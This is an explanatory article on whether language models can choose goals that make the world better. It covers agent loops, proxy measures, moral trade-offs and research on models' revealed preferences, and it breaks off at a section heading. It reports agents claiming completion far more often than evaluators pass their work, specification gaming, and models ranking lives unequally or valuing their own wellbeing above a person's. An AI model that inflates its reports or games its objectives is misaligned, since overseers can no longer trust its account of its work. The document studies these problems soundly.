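# Can a Language Model Be Trusted to Choose Goals That Make the World Better?

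## What it means to let a language model choose its own goal

A language model is a computer program that produces text in answer to text. People can give one a broad aim, which is a vague instruction such as "make the world better" or "reduce suffering", and leave it to decide what to work on. With suitable software, the model can then do the work itself. Neither of these aims specifies a place, a group of people or a quantity, so the model has to supply all three. A model-proposed goal is one that a model writes for itself or for other AI systems, rather than one it receives from a person.

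A model can achieve a goal it chose and leave the world no better. It can also choose a more useful goal than the person instructing it would have thought of. The outcome depends on how developers built the model, what it does with the goal, and who checks it.

### Language models, training and agents

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of connected units arranged in layers. Training adjusts the strength of the connections (the "weights") each time the network wrongly guesses the next word of a text. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) describe next-word prediction as a powerful but far from perfect stand-in for the developers' goal of getting a sensible response to any prompt.

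According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first pre-train a network on billions or trillions of examples, which yields a base model that can continue almost any kind of text. Post-training then narrows what the model produces. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the others. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they reward answers that are demonstrably correct, mostly in maths and code. This second method does little to teach a model which goals would make the world better, because no program can check that the way it can check whether code works. What a model offers as a good goal therefore reflects human writing and whatever judgements its developers used as reward.

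On its own, a language model returns text and stops. An agent is a language model that software, called scaffolding, runs repeatedly, with tools such as a web browser and a memory that carries notes from one step to the next. At each step, the model writes out an action, and the scaffolding carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. Because users normally state an agent's goal in ordinary language, it is easy to have the model write the goal instead.

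Words like "choose" and "judge" describe what such a system outputs and leave open whether anything in it resembles human wanting. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) similarly call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the network represents the goal.

### The loop in six steps

A model that sets its own goals works in a loop, and each pass through the loop is called a round. For example, a charity worker might give an agent an email account, a phone line and $2,000.

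1. A broad aim goes in. The charity worker types "make the world better".
2. The model proposes a goal. It writes: "Reduce loneliness among people over 75 in this town."
3. The model makes the goal measurable by picking a target, a quantity the agent can count and work to raise. Nobody keeps a running measure of the town's loneliness, so the model picks the number of friendly phone calls that volunteers complete each week, and aims for 300.
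4. The agent acts. It emails local clubs, finds volunteers who offer ten hours a week between them, and books the calls.
5. The model judges the result. The call log shows 340 calls, and the model records the goal as achieved.
6. The model proposes the next goal, which is 1,000 calls a week across the county.

Human review means that a person checks something and has the power to reject or change it. It can happen at any of these points or at none. The charity worker might read the goal before any money goes out, look over the plan, or see only the final report.

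No single step here is foolish. But 340 calls in ten hours average less than two minutes each, and a hurried call to someone cooking dinner counts the same as a call to someone who had spoken to nobody all week. By step 6 the agent is working from the call count, and the record no longer mentions loneliness. Nobody asked whether the $2,000 would have done more good on something else.

The judging in step 5 also has a weakness. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Holds the Pen?* that in most agent systems the same model acts, evaluates the outcome and declares the task complete. On the Skills-Bench benchmark, they found that agents claimed completion 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points more often than the official evaluator passed their work. The charity worker's agent has no official evaluator, only a call log and its own interpretation of that log.

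### True value and its stand-ins

An outcome's true value, *U*, is how much better it really makes the world. People disagree about which standard of "better" is correct, and the definition leaves that open; *U* is the outcome's score by the correct standard, whatever that is. Nobody can observe *U* directly, so people and machines use something observable in its place, called a proxy, *P*. The loop layers three proxies: the written goal stands in for a better world, the call count stands in for the written goal, and the model's verdict stands in for a proper look at what the calls did.

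The central question about model-proposed goals is how closely *P* follows *U* at each step. It helps to be exact about what "closely" has to mean. Suppose an agent picks one option from a set. Let *b* be the option with the highest true value and *p* the option with the highest proxy score. Choosing by the proxy then costs

*L* = *U*(*b*) − *U*(*p*).

The loss *L* is zero whenever the option the proxy ranks highest is also the best one, even if the proxy ranks everything below it wrongly. A crude proxy can therefore be good enough, which is the main reason not to dismiss the idea of a model-written goal at the outset. But a proxy can also agree with *U* on nearly every option and still produce a large loss, if the exception is the option that scores highest. For example, the volunteers' ten hours would cover 300 calls of two minutes or 20 conversations of half an hour. If the long conversations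 are what relieves loneliness, the call count favours the wrong plan by a factor of fifteen, even though more calls probably do go with less loneliness in most towns. Pursuing the proxy can make this worse. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once someone makes it a target.

### Ideal, design and revealed specification

Machine-learning researchers ran into this problem long before agents wrote their own goals. They call the task of stating what people want precisely enough for a machine to pursue it value specification. In 2018 Ortega, Maini and others at DeepMind separated three levels of specification, which Rudner and Toner explain with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description that fully matches the designer's wishes, such as moving the mug within a certain time and breaking nothing. The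 design specification is what the designer builds in, such as a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot does. Rudner and Toner also give an office example, in which managers want staff to understand a topic and so require a yearly training session, which employees attend but mostly ignore.

The levels fit the loop fairly well. The ideal specification is what the charity worker meant by "make the world better", the design specification is the written goal and its target, and the revealed specification is the agent's conduct in step 4. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) treats the gap between ideal and design as a mistake by the designer, who in ordinary machine learning also knows what the system is for. In the loop, the model writes the design specification. It then compares its conduct with that specification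 in step 5, and the two can match perfectly without the model checking either against the ideal.

The ideal specification is also not quite the same as *U*, because designers can want something harmful. Rudner and Toner add that a close match between ideal and revealed specification is necessary for trustworthy AI but not sufficient. When the aim is as open as "make the world better," the ideal specification is close to *U*, because the person is asking for whatever is in fact good.

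A system can go wrong because its design specification is flawed, or despite a correct one. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call the first kind of failure specification gaming, in which behaviour satisfies the letter of an objective but misses the intended outcome, as when a student copies another's homework to get the right answers. Shah and colleagues demonstrate the second kind with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten sample dialogues, each about a sum with two unknown quantities, in which the computer asks for the missing values and then answers. The prompt told the model to give the answer once it knew all the values. Given 6 + 2, where nothing is missing, Gopher asked "What's 6?" The samples fitted the intended rule, but they fitted a rule of always asking at least one question before answering just as well. So a sound goal in step 2 does not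 guarantee that it will be pursued in step 4.

### What exactly the model is choosing

"The AI sets its own goals" can mean three different arrangements, and people often run them together.

In the most open arrangement, the model chooses the aim itself. Nobody has asked it to make the world better, so it could decide to write novels or collect money instead. More often, a person sets the aim and the model chooses a goal that serves it, as the charity worker's agent did. In the most limited arrangement, the person has already chosen the goal of reducing loneliness in this town, and perhaps how to measure it, and the model only works out whom to email and when. Most everyday use of agents is like this. An agent's skill at planning steps is weak evidence that it would choose good goals, because a person has already chosen the goal it is working towards.

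How much the model decides also depends on how much the instruction rules out. A person who tells a model to "make the world better" has given it an aim, but that aim rules out so little that the model decides nearly as much as it would with no instruction. Ending hunger is a much narrower aim, though a person or a model still has to decide whom to feed first.

### From self-set goals in games to long-running agents

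Agents that set their own goals are older than chatbots and come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) calls these agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". It defines a goal as a pair, *g* = (*z*, *R*), where *z* is a compact representation of the goal and *R* is a function that measures progress towards it. In the loop, *z* corresponds to step 2 and *R* to step 3, and an autotelic agent has to produce both.

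A later system used a language model for most of this work. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, put a learning agent in a text-based kitchen where it could take 25 actions per attempt. A single model, ChatGPT, described what the agent had achieved, proposed new goals by chaining two to four that the agent had already mastered, and judged whether the agent had reached them. A typical goal was to slice a yellow potato. The agent learned a wide range of skills without any hand-written goals. But the goals were meant to provide variety, so even a silly one taught the agent something, and none had to improve the kitchen.

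Experiments with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, added the moral aim. In the six runs described in *AGI Alignment Experiments*, an undated post on OpenAI's developer forum, the model wrote as RAVEN, an artificial general intelligence that "can do anything". Each run gave RAVEN one of three briefs. The first told it to reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding, goals that David Shapiro had proposed. The second told it to maximise humans' future freedom of action, and the third gave it no goals. Each brief was used once with a base model and once with a version trained to follow instructions. For twenty rounds, the program summarised everything so far, put the brief and the summary into a prompt, and let the model continue RAVEN's thoughts.

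On the base model, the run with Shapiro's trio began with a resolve to prevent all suffering. By round 7 the text was about how an AI could know what people consider suffering, and by round 20 it included an argument that the goals should not mention prosperity. The post rates this run "intrinsically stable" because it stayed on the subject. That seems generous, since a system that drops one of its three goals has changed what it is pursuing. The run with the freedom brief had turned into a book review about nanotechnology by round 17, and with no goals the base model was repeating "I am the best" by round 7. The instruction-trained model, also given no goals, was writing about making the world a better place by round 7 and was still doing so at round 20. Nobody had supplied that aim, so it most likely came from training. These findings are based on one run per condition and the experimenter's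 own reading of the output, and RAVEN could only write.

Auto-GPT added the ability to act. The game developer Toran Bruce Richards uploaded it on March 30, 2023, according to Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*. At first, users gave the program an objective and a set of goals, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, and it prompted GPT-4 repeatedly to meet them. Within weeks, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT v0.3.0*, a release from Richards's company, let users type a single line such as "make pong" and have the software generate the initial prompt. The release also added a running summary of earlier steps and an option for the system to evaluate its own plans.

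A prompt that taivop (2023) posted online in May can be used to have a model turn a one-line request into up to five "highly effective goals" for an agent. For the request "Help me with marketing my business", the sample goals include finding "quick wins and cost-effective campaigns". None of the sample goals contains a number, so the agent would still have to decide what counts as success.

In BabyAGI, which the investor Yohei Nakajima released at about the same time, a person sets the objective and the model writes and reorders the task list. The sample configuration in Kanaries' *Introducing Babyagi*, a software vendor's guide, sets the objective to "Solve world hunger". The guide also describes a common rule, which is to stop when the model proposes a task already on the list, since it presumably has no new ones to add. The program can therefore stop without any check on whether its work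 has reduced hunger.

In 2023 these were mostly curiosities. Nakajima's original version did not even carry out the tasks it wrote, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist whom Kahn interviewed, thought the most immediate risk was accidentally running up a bill for using the model. Agents have improved quickly since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks they can complete doubles about every seven months, and reports that the best systems at the time had a 50% success rate on tasks of just over two hours. By late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and in projects such as the AI Village groups of them work on open-ended goals for weeks. The early agents usually lost track of the task before a badly chosen goal could do much harm, but an agent that can work on a task for days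 may well carry out such a goal.

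## Why "make the world better" does not settle what to aim at

To turn "make the world better" into a goal, a language model has to decide whose good counts, what their good consists of, and how to add up benefits to different individuals. It also has to decide how much weight to give a small chance of a very large effect, and whether a benefit is worth less if it comes later. Knowing more about the world would not settle these questions, because people who agree on every fact can still disagree about all of them.

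### Four projects and the rules that rank them

Suppose an agent has enough money for only one of these projects:

- Project A gives 1,000 adults one extra healthy year each.
- Project B gives 30 infants 30 more years of life each.
- Project C slightly eases the lives of a million hens.
- Project D cuts by one in a million the chance of a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people alive.

Project D averts 8,000 expected deaths, which is the number of people at risk multiplied by the reduction in that risk, but it very probably saves nobody. The figures for D assume that the people it saves would live another 40 years on average. Each project ranks first under some rule that a reasonable person might hold.

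| Project | A rule that ranks it first | The comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A | Add up healthy years for people and ignore very small chances | 1,000 years, against 900 for B |
| B | Choose the largest expected benefit to any one individual | 30 years per infant, against one year per adult in A and about 21 minutes per person in D |
| C | Add up welfare for people and animals and ignore very small chances | More than A, if the relief to each hen is worth over a thousandth of a healthy human year |
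| D | Add up expected years of human life | About 320,000 years |

C can come first only if hens count. It beats A if slightly easing a hen's life is worth more than a thousandth of a year of healthy human life, or just under nine hours. There is no agreed way to make that comparison. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks whether animals and people not yet born count, and adds that the natural environment may have a value of its own. None of the four totals would include that value.

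How much good B does depends heavily on what counts as good. If good means getting what one wants, most of what B provides would not count, because a six-month-old has no wishes about being 25. Wants are a poor guide for adults as well. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had hard lives may want less because they have learned to expect little. A model that measured need by asking people what they wanted could direct help away from these people.

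The order of A and B also depends on how the years are weighted. Their totals differ by only 100 years, so counting an infant's year as 1.12 adult years puts B ahead. Someone might weight the years this way because dying in infancy seems a worse misfortune than losing a year of adulthood.

Ignoring small chances altogether can hide serious harm. In *Superintelligence 24*, an online reading-group discussion, a commenter estimated that coal power kills about a hundred people per terawatt-hour. At that rate, the power one American uses would cause a death roughly every 670 years. Someone who rounds this down to zero has no reason to switch to a cleaner fuel, although the deaths across a whole country are many. But a model that never rounded down could justify almost any project by imagining a big enough benefit. If the future could hold 10²⁷ lives, for example, cutting the risk of extinction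 by one in 10²⁰ would save ten million expected lives and beat D by a factor of more than a thousand, even though no evidence could distinguish a chance that small from zero.

Timing can change the order again. If the disaster would strike a century from now, and the model discounts future benefits at 6% a year, D's 320,000 years shrink to about 940, slightly fewer than A's. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Gabriel quotes, holds that people matter equally whenever they live. On that view D keeps its full value, and is worth even more if the count includes the later generations whom the disaster would keep from being born.

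All these decisions can go unnoticed in a written goal. "Save as many healthy years of human life per dollar as possible" excludes the hens and gives infants no priority, though it looks like a practical choice about efficiency. The stakes are also large. Choosing A over D gives up 319,000 expected years if expected years are the correct standard, while choosing D over A gives up 1,000 years if the correct standard ignores tiny chances.

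A model could hedge by giving each moral theory a probability of being correct. Suppose it gives 99% to the view that tiny chances should count for nothing and 1% to the expected-years rule. D still scores 1% of 320,000 years, or 3,200 years, which is more than three times A's total. The theory with the largest numbers then determines the choice, even when the model considers it very unlikely to be correct. The calculation also assumes that a year is worth the same under both theories. Gabriel objects to such methods because other people can reasonably assign different probabilities, and the person who hedges still has no way to convince them.

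### Having the machine work out what people would want

Designers could tell a machine how to find answers to the five questions instead of answering them themselves. *Indirect normativity*, Pablo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. The entry refers readers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One option in the book is to tell the machine to do what is morally right and rely on its greater intelligence to find out what that is. According to a reader's chapter notes, *Superintelligence* (2020), if the machine can't find any moral truth, it falls back on what people would want or shuts itself down.

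The fallback is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an older proposal from Yudkowsky (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A respects his decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts. CEV extends this idea to everyone. The machine would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would then act where those predicted wishes agree.

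Yudkowsky names three things that weaken a prediction of a person's future wishes. "Spread" means that the wishes are unpredictable, "muddle" that they contradict one another, and "distance" that the person's present self would struggle to understand them. Agreement depends on the strength and clarity of wishes as well as on numbers, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people can outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. If the wishes are too chaotic to predict, the machine calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down. By the time he published the essay, Yudkowsky had demoted the rules about agreement to possible later additions and was calling the text obsolete.

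A goal-proposing model that followed this approach would try to predict which of the four projects people would back after much learning and reflection. D has an advantage because nearly everyone would want to prevent a disaster that would kill them, but they might still prefer B. The parents of the 30 infants could understand every fact about D and still refuse to trade their children for a one-in-a-million chance. The calculation leaves out the hens' own wishes. Yudkowsky would start from existing humans and let their extrapolated wishes decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. He also expects moral growth, and lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the practices that people might one day see as crimes. Hens would therefore count if people, on reflection, would be horrified at how they live.

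No language model can carry out this extrapolation. It can only write down its prediction of what a wiser humanity would want. Readers made this objection to *Alignment*, a post about telling a language model to do what the user would have wanted. Any text on the internet about what a wiser humanity would want is invented, so a model that predicts text will predict invented wishes. The objection applies most clearly to a base model, but post-training doesn't remove it, because developers have no judgements from a wiser humanity to use as reward.

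People's extrapolated wishes may also never converge, a problem that LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists alongside the difficulty of building the system. If they don't converge, the system should output no goal. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends extrapolated volition only for developers who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI on complicated targets.

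Yudkowsky's more modest rule for ordinary life is that a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict badly and are too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good. A language model could follow that rule today by proposing a goal, explaining it and dropping it if the person still objects. This protects the person who gave the instruction but not the infants or the hens, because nobody has asked them.

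### Looking for fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel doubts that finding the correct moral theory would solve the problem, because reasonable people would still disagree, and evidence and argument alone would probably not persuade them. Building one theory into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who don't accept it. He also argues that following a person's intentions isn't enough. If someone intends the machine to "do what is best for everyone", it needs some account of values to carry that out. He proposes looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and considers three ways to find them.

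Human rights are one possible source, because people in many traditions endorse them for different reasons. Rights against violence and interference have the widest support, but they only prohibit actions, and none of the four projects violates them, so all four remain. Rights to health care and nutrition would favour A and B over C, though they have less support around the world. They also don't settle whether the adults or the infants should come first.

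Another method is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Gabriel thinks they might insist that AI benefit the world's worst-off people. That would favour B, if an infant who is about to die is worse off than an adult who stands to lose a year. But suppose someone behind the veil wants the longest expected life and has an equal chance of being any of 8 billion people. D would add about 21 minutes to that person's expected life, A about four seconds and B slightly less than A. The choice between B and D therefore depends on how the chooser treats risk. The method also leaves open whether the chooser could be an animal, such as a hen.

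People could also vote, but majority preferences can be circular. If one voter ranks A above B above D, another ranks B above D above A, and a third ranks D above A above B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to D, and two prefer D to A. Gabriel cites Kenneth Arrow and others, who proved that any rule for consistently combining individual rankings breaks some very mild condition of reasonableness. He concedes that such methods seem unable to settle deeper questions about who counts, how to measure their good and how to add it up. He still sees a case for voting and public discussion, because they can make a decision legitimate even when they can't show that it is correct.

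A model taking this approach would look for a goal it could defend to people with very different moral views, or consult the people affected about a shortlist. This is useful because the goal only has to be acceptable, not the best. Hardly anyone would object to saving the infants, even if they would have spent the money on something else. The approach works badly when the beneficiaries can't take part in the agreement, as with hens and future people. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices. If our treatment of hens is also a serious injustice, a model looking for goals that everyone accepts would probably miss it.

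### Why preferences are not the same as values

A developer might hope to avoid moral theory by measuring what people prefer and adding the results together. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for this. Suppose that every person's preferences obey the standard axioms of expected utility, which require someone to rank any two options consistently and to weigh outcomes by their probability. Suppose also that a planner obeys those axioms and follows any preference that everybody shares. Harsanyi proved that the planner must then rank each outcome *x* by a weighted sum,

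*W*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*),

where *u*ᵢ measures how well *x* satisfies person *i*'s preferences and *w*ᵢ is that person's weight. The theorem also requires everyone to share the same beliefs. The axioms answer the question about small chances, since the planner has to multiply by the probability however small it is. They do not determine who is on the list or what the weights should be. With only people on the list and equal weights, D would probably win. If the planner adds a million hens, the result depends on how their welfare compares with ours.

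*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) rejects the idea that preferences are a basic measure of what matters. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and a recorded preference leaves the reasons out. For example, two people may both prefer saving infants' lives to extending other people's lives, one because infants are helpless and the other because saving a life matters more than extending one. They could easily disagree about whether to extend people's lives or help hens, because hens are helpless too. A model that had learned only their first choice could not predict the second.

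People also have gaps in their preferences, meaning pairs of options where they neither prefer one nor rate the two as equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom. If the two countries were exactly tied for that person, a small improvement to either would make them prefer it, but a person with a preference gap may still be unable to choose.

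If true value has gaps like this, no single number *U* can describe it, and for some pairs of projects the loss from choosing the wrong one is undefined. A score would hide this, because any two numbers can be compared.

The critique also applies to how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people usually judge something specific, such as how well a response follows an instruction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this judging "goodness-of-a-kind" rather than goodness overall, and expect such judgements to generalise poorly to other contexts. For example, a model could learn what a convincing charity proposal looks like without learning which charity does the most good.

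They suggest training an AI system to meet standards that suit its role, with those standards negotiated by the people affected. In their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows a person's values, and when the options are hard to compare, it helps the person choose without claiming to know which is best. Given the four projects, such a model would explain the assumptions behind each one and let the person decide.

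That would often be the most honest response. But it doesn't help someone who has asked the model to decide, and an agent working unattended has nobody to hand the decision to. An assistant's standards don't fit this case well either, because the four projects mainly affect people and animals other than the user. For such cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues turn to agreement among everyone with a stake. Where no agreement exists, they would accept norms that people would agree on hypothetically. The model then has to guess what those norms are, much as it would have to guess under CEV, though agreeing on a few limits should be easier than ranking every outcome.

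### Have language models already eased the problem?

AI systems in older discussions often failed at something much simpler than choosing among the four projects. In Yudkowsky's example, a person wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out. Nate Soares used the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where researchers warned that human values were too complex to write down.

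Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, contends that language models have removed much of this difficulty. He distinguishes producing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person from getting a machine to care about that function. He argues that GPT-4 was already close to doing the first. Anyone could describe an outcome to it, ask whether it was good, and usually get a sensible answer. It also tended to do what people meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, but he argues that MIRI's researchers had expected both tasks to be hard and should become more optimistic now that the first looks easier.

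Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He wrote that putting something into a machine's preferences is different from putting it into its predictions. A similar distinction goes back to David Hume, who held that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act. *Superintelligence 9*, a post from the reading group on Bostrom's book, sets out the opposing view that if some moral beliefs do motivate action, a sufficiently intelligent machine that learned the moral truth would act on it. Bostrom avoided relying on Hume when he argued that high intelligence can go with almost any goal.

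Another critic compared asking GPT-4 what is good to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers. The critic argued that this person could also tell good outcomes from bad, yet nobody thinks that solves the problem of controlling a superintelligence. A defender of Barnett's position answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. Someone else asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. None of the replies offered a measurement that would settle this.

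The distinction between knowing and caring matters less when a model proposes a goal than when it acts on one. If a model writes a sensible goal and a person reads it before any money is spent, the person benefits from what the model knows, regardless of what, if anything, motivates it. Once the model starts sending emails and judging its own results, its knowledge helps only if it affects what the model does. The earlier Gopher example, in which a model asked a needless question although its prompt told it to answer, shows that a model can fail to act on what it knows even in a simple task.

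Barnett's evidence is strongest where nearly everyone agrees. People don't want their mothers thrown out of buildings, so a model that matches an average person gets that case right. The four projects have no average answer to match. A current model can state all four rules and argue for each, probably better than most people could, and it would still have to pick one. Models have become much better at interpreting instructions, but someone who types "make the world better" may not have decided what they mean.

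Extreme cases are a separate worry. In a comment on Barnett's post, the researcher Vojta Kovarik accepted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense. He wanted powerful systems to care about them robustly, to care about nothing else, and to keep caring when they pursue a goal much harder. Suppose an agent that aims to reduce suffering considers a drug that leaves a million hens barely conscious. Suffering would fall, possibly by more than under C. But few people have ever thought about whether this would be good for the hens, so a model trained on human writing and ratings has little to learn from. An agent that searches widely for the highest score is more likely to find options like this than a person choosing among familiar charities. Inverse reward design, which treats a stated objective as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations they had in mind,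 is one attempt to handle unfamiliar cases.

Yudkowsky also objected that the qualities one would most want in a very powerful system, such as having little impact and accepting correction, are not everyday human values and so are missing from the training text. A commenter replied that people do write about these ideas. It seems right that a model can learn about them from text, and a model can explain what it means to accept correction. But its explanation is poor evidence that it would accept correction when doing so conflicted with its goal.

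So a charity worker can reasonably expect a current model to reject a goal that almost everyone would find monstrous. It is harder to predict from these arguments which of the four projects the model would choose, though researchers have begun to measure what models prefer.

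## What language models count as better

A current model can argue for any of the four projects, so its arguments are poor evidence of which one it would pick. Researchers instead have models choose between outcomes or divide up money, then infer from those choices what standard the models follow. Researchers supply the options in the experiments below, but other experiments let a model write its own goal.

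### From forced choices to a scale of value

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and allowed it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten times in each order, so a model that always picks "A" when it has no preference ends up choosing each outcome half the time.

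Because a model's answers vary, the next step was to fit a random-utility model. This is a statistical model in which the value of an outcome fluctuates from one answer to the next. Each outcome *x* has an average value *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), and the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance along the bell curve into a probability. If the averages are equal, the chance is 50%. If *x* is one unit ahead and the two variances add up to one, the chance is about 84%.

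Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965 of them, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value or had appeared in few comparisons. They then adjusted the 1,000 averages and variances until the formula matched the answers as closely as possible. For GPT-4o, the fitted values correctly predicted 92.0% of choices on pairs left out of the fitting, while values fitted to random answers predicted 50.3%.

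Across 23 models, the fit improved with general ability. The largest models ranked outcomes in a circle (preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*) in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples.

So a large model answers these questions as if it had a ranking. These tests don't show whether the ranking is good, since a model that always put kayaks above poverty reduction would pass all of them. A consistent standard also has a drawback in a loop, because an agent that misjudges what matters will misjudge it the same way in each round.

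Some other results bear on the questions that separated the four projects. Larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, the rule that ranks Project D first. But the gambles were ones like a 50% chance of $100, and a model might treat a one-in-a-million chance differently. GPT-4o also chose between $1,000 now and other sums one to 60 months later. Its answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, as people's discounting tends to. If that curve held for a century, it would reduce D's value less than a fixed yearly rate that starts equally steep.

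Mazeika and colleagues also asked questions without a list of options, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time. This links the ranking to models' open-ended answers, although the models were answering hypothetical questions, not making real decisions.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

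The result that drew most attention concerns lives. Mazeika and colleagues had models compare different numbers of lives from different countries, and for each country *X* they fitted the curve

*U*_X(*N*) = *a*_X ln(*N*) + *b*_X,

where *N* is the number of lives. Here *U* is the value implied by the model's choices, which need not match true value. Two groups count as equal when their curves give the same value. If the curves for Japan and the United States have the same slope *a*, one Japanese life equals

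*N* = exp( (*b*_Japan − *b*_US) / *a* )

GPT-4o's figure was roughly ten American lives. The model also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* puts the widest gap in these results at about 20 American lives to one Nigerian life. In a similar comparison using years of healthy life, GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

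Because of the logarithm, a moderate bias can produce a ratio as large as ten. Suppose that *a* is 0.25 and that the variances of the two outcomes add up to one. A ratio of ten then requires a gap in value of 0.25 × ln(10), or about 0.58. A model with that gap would choose one Japanese life over one American life 72% of the time, and the American life the other 28%.

For an agent that sets goals, the shape of the curve may matter more than the ranking of countries. On a logarithmic curve, going from 1,000 lives to 10,000 adds the same value as going from one life to ten. A model that valued years of life this way would see little difference between Project A's 1,000 years and Project B's 900. It would also value going from 1,000 years to Project D's 320,000 less than going from one year to 1,000.

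Critics questioned what the exchange rates mean. One pointed out that "willing to trade" suggests GPT-4o would treat one Japanese life as worth ten American ones when giving military advice or comparing charities, which nobody had tested. The original question also doesn't make clear what happens to the people in the option the model rejects. When another critic reran the experiment with wording that made their deaths explicit, the rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. The paper's first author replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so different answers are to be expected. He also reported that letting a model reason before answering brings the rates much closer to one.

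In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare every pair among the same 11 countries, in both directions, and repeated the exercise three times. When the model had to answer on a four-point scale with no middle, it favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth answer, "No preference", it gave that answer in 100% of the comparisons.

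The bias may still be real. Models may have learned to answer "no preference" when nationality comes up, and a forced choice may reveal which way they lean when that answer is unavailable. A slight leaning that shows up only when the model has to pick would explain both results, but a settled view that one person is worth ten others would not, because a model with that view would have no reason to choose the neutral answer every time. In practice, agents face choices both with and without a neutral option. An agent with $2,000 can often split the money between two towns, but if it can afford only one clinic, it has to decide where to build it.

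### What survives the criticism

Khan and colleagues found the same instability well beyond questions about lives. They gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and changed only the order of the answers or whether the model replied with a number or in words. The shift was often larger than the typical difference between two countries' populations (one standard deviation of the differences between countries). They also had models compare job applicants' cover letters written to express opposing cultural values, such as long-term and short-term thinking. Asking the models for reasons before the rating produced the largest shift.

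Mazeika and colleagues ran their own checks, with more reassuring results. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, rephrased the questions, and placed them after long passages of code. The fitted values from the different versions correlated strongly.

These findings are compatible. The 500 outcomes range from a coffee mug to a global catastrophe, so the overall ranking can stay almost the same while small differences within it, such as those between countries, change a great deal. A person can be fairly confident that a large model will rank a fall in poverty above a free kayak, however they phrase the question. But the choice between the four projects depends on numbers such as how many hens equal one person or how many Americans equal one Nigerian, and the numbers a model gives for these deserve much less trust.

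Developers can also change the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. A language model played the citizens, using profiles drawn from US census data, so the training moved one model towards another model's simulation of public opinion. In a separate test, larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strongest preferences had reversed. The researchers note that this is not evidence that current models resist being changed.

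### Who deserves the money

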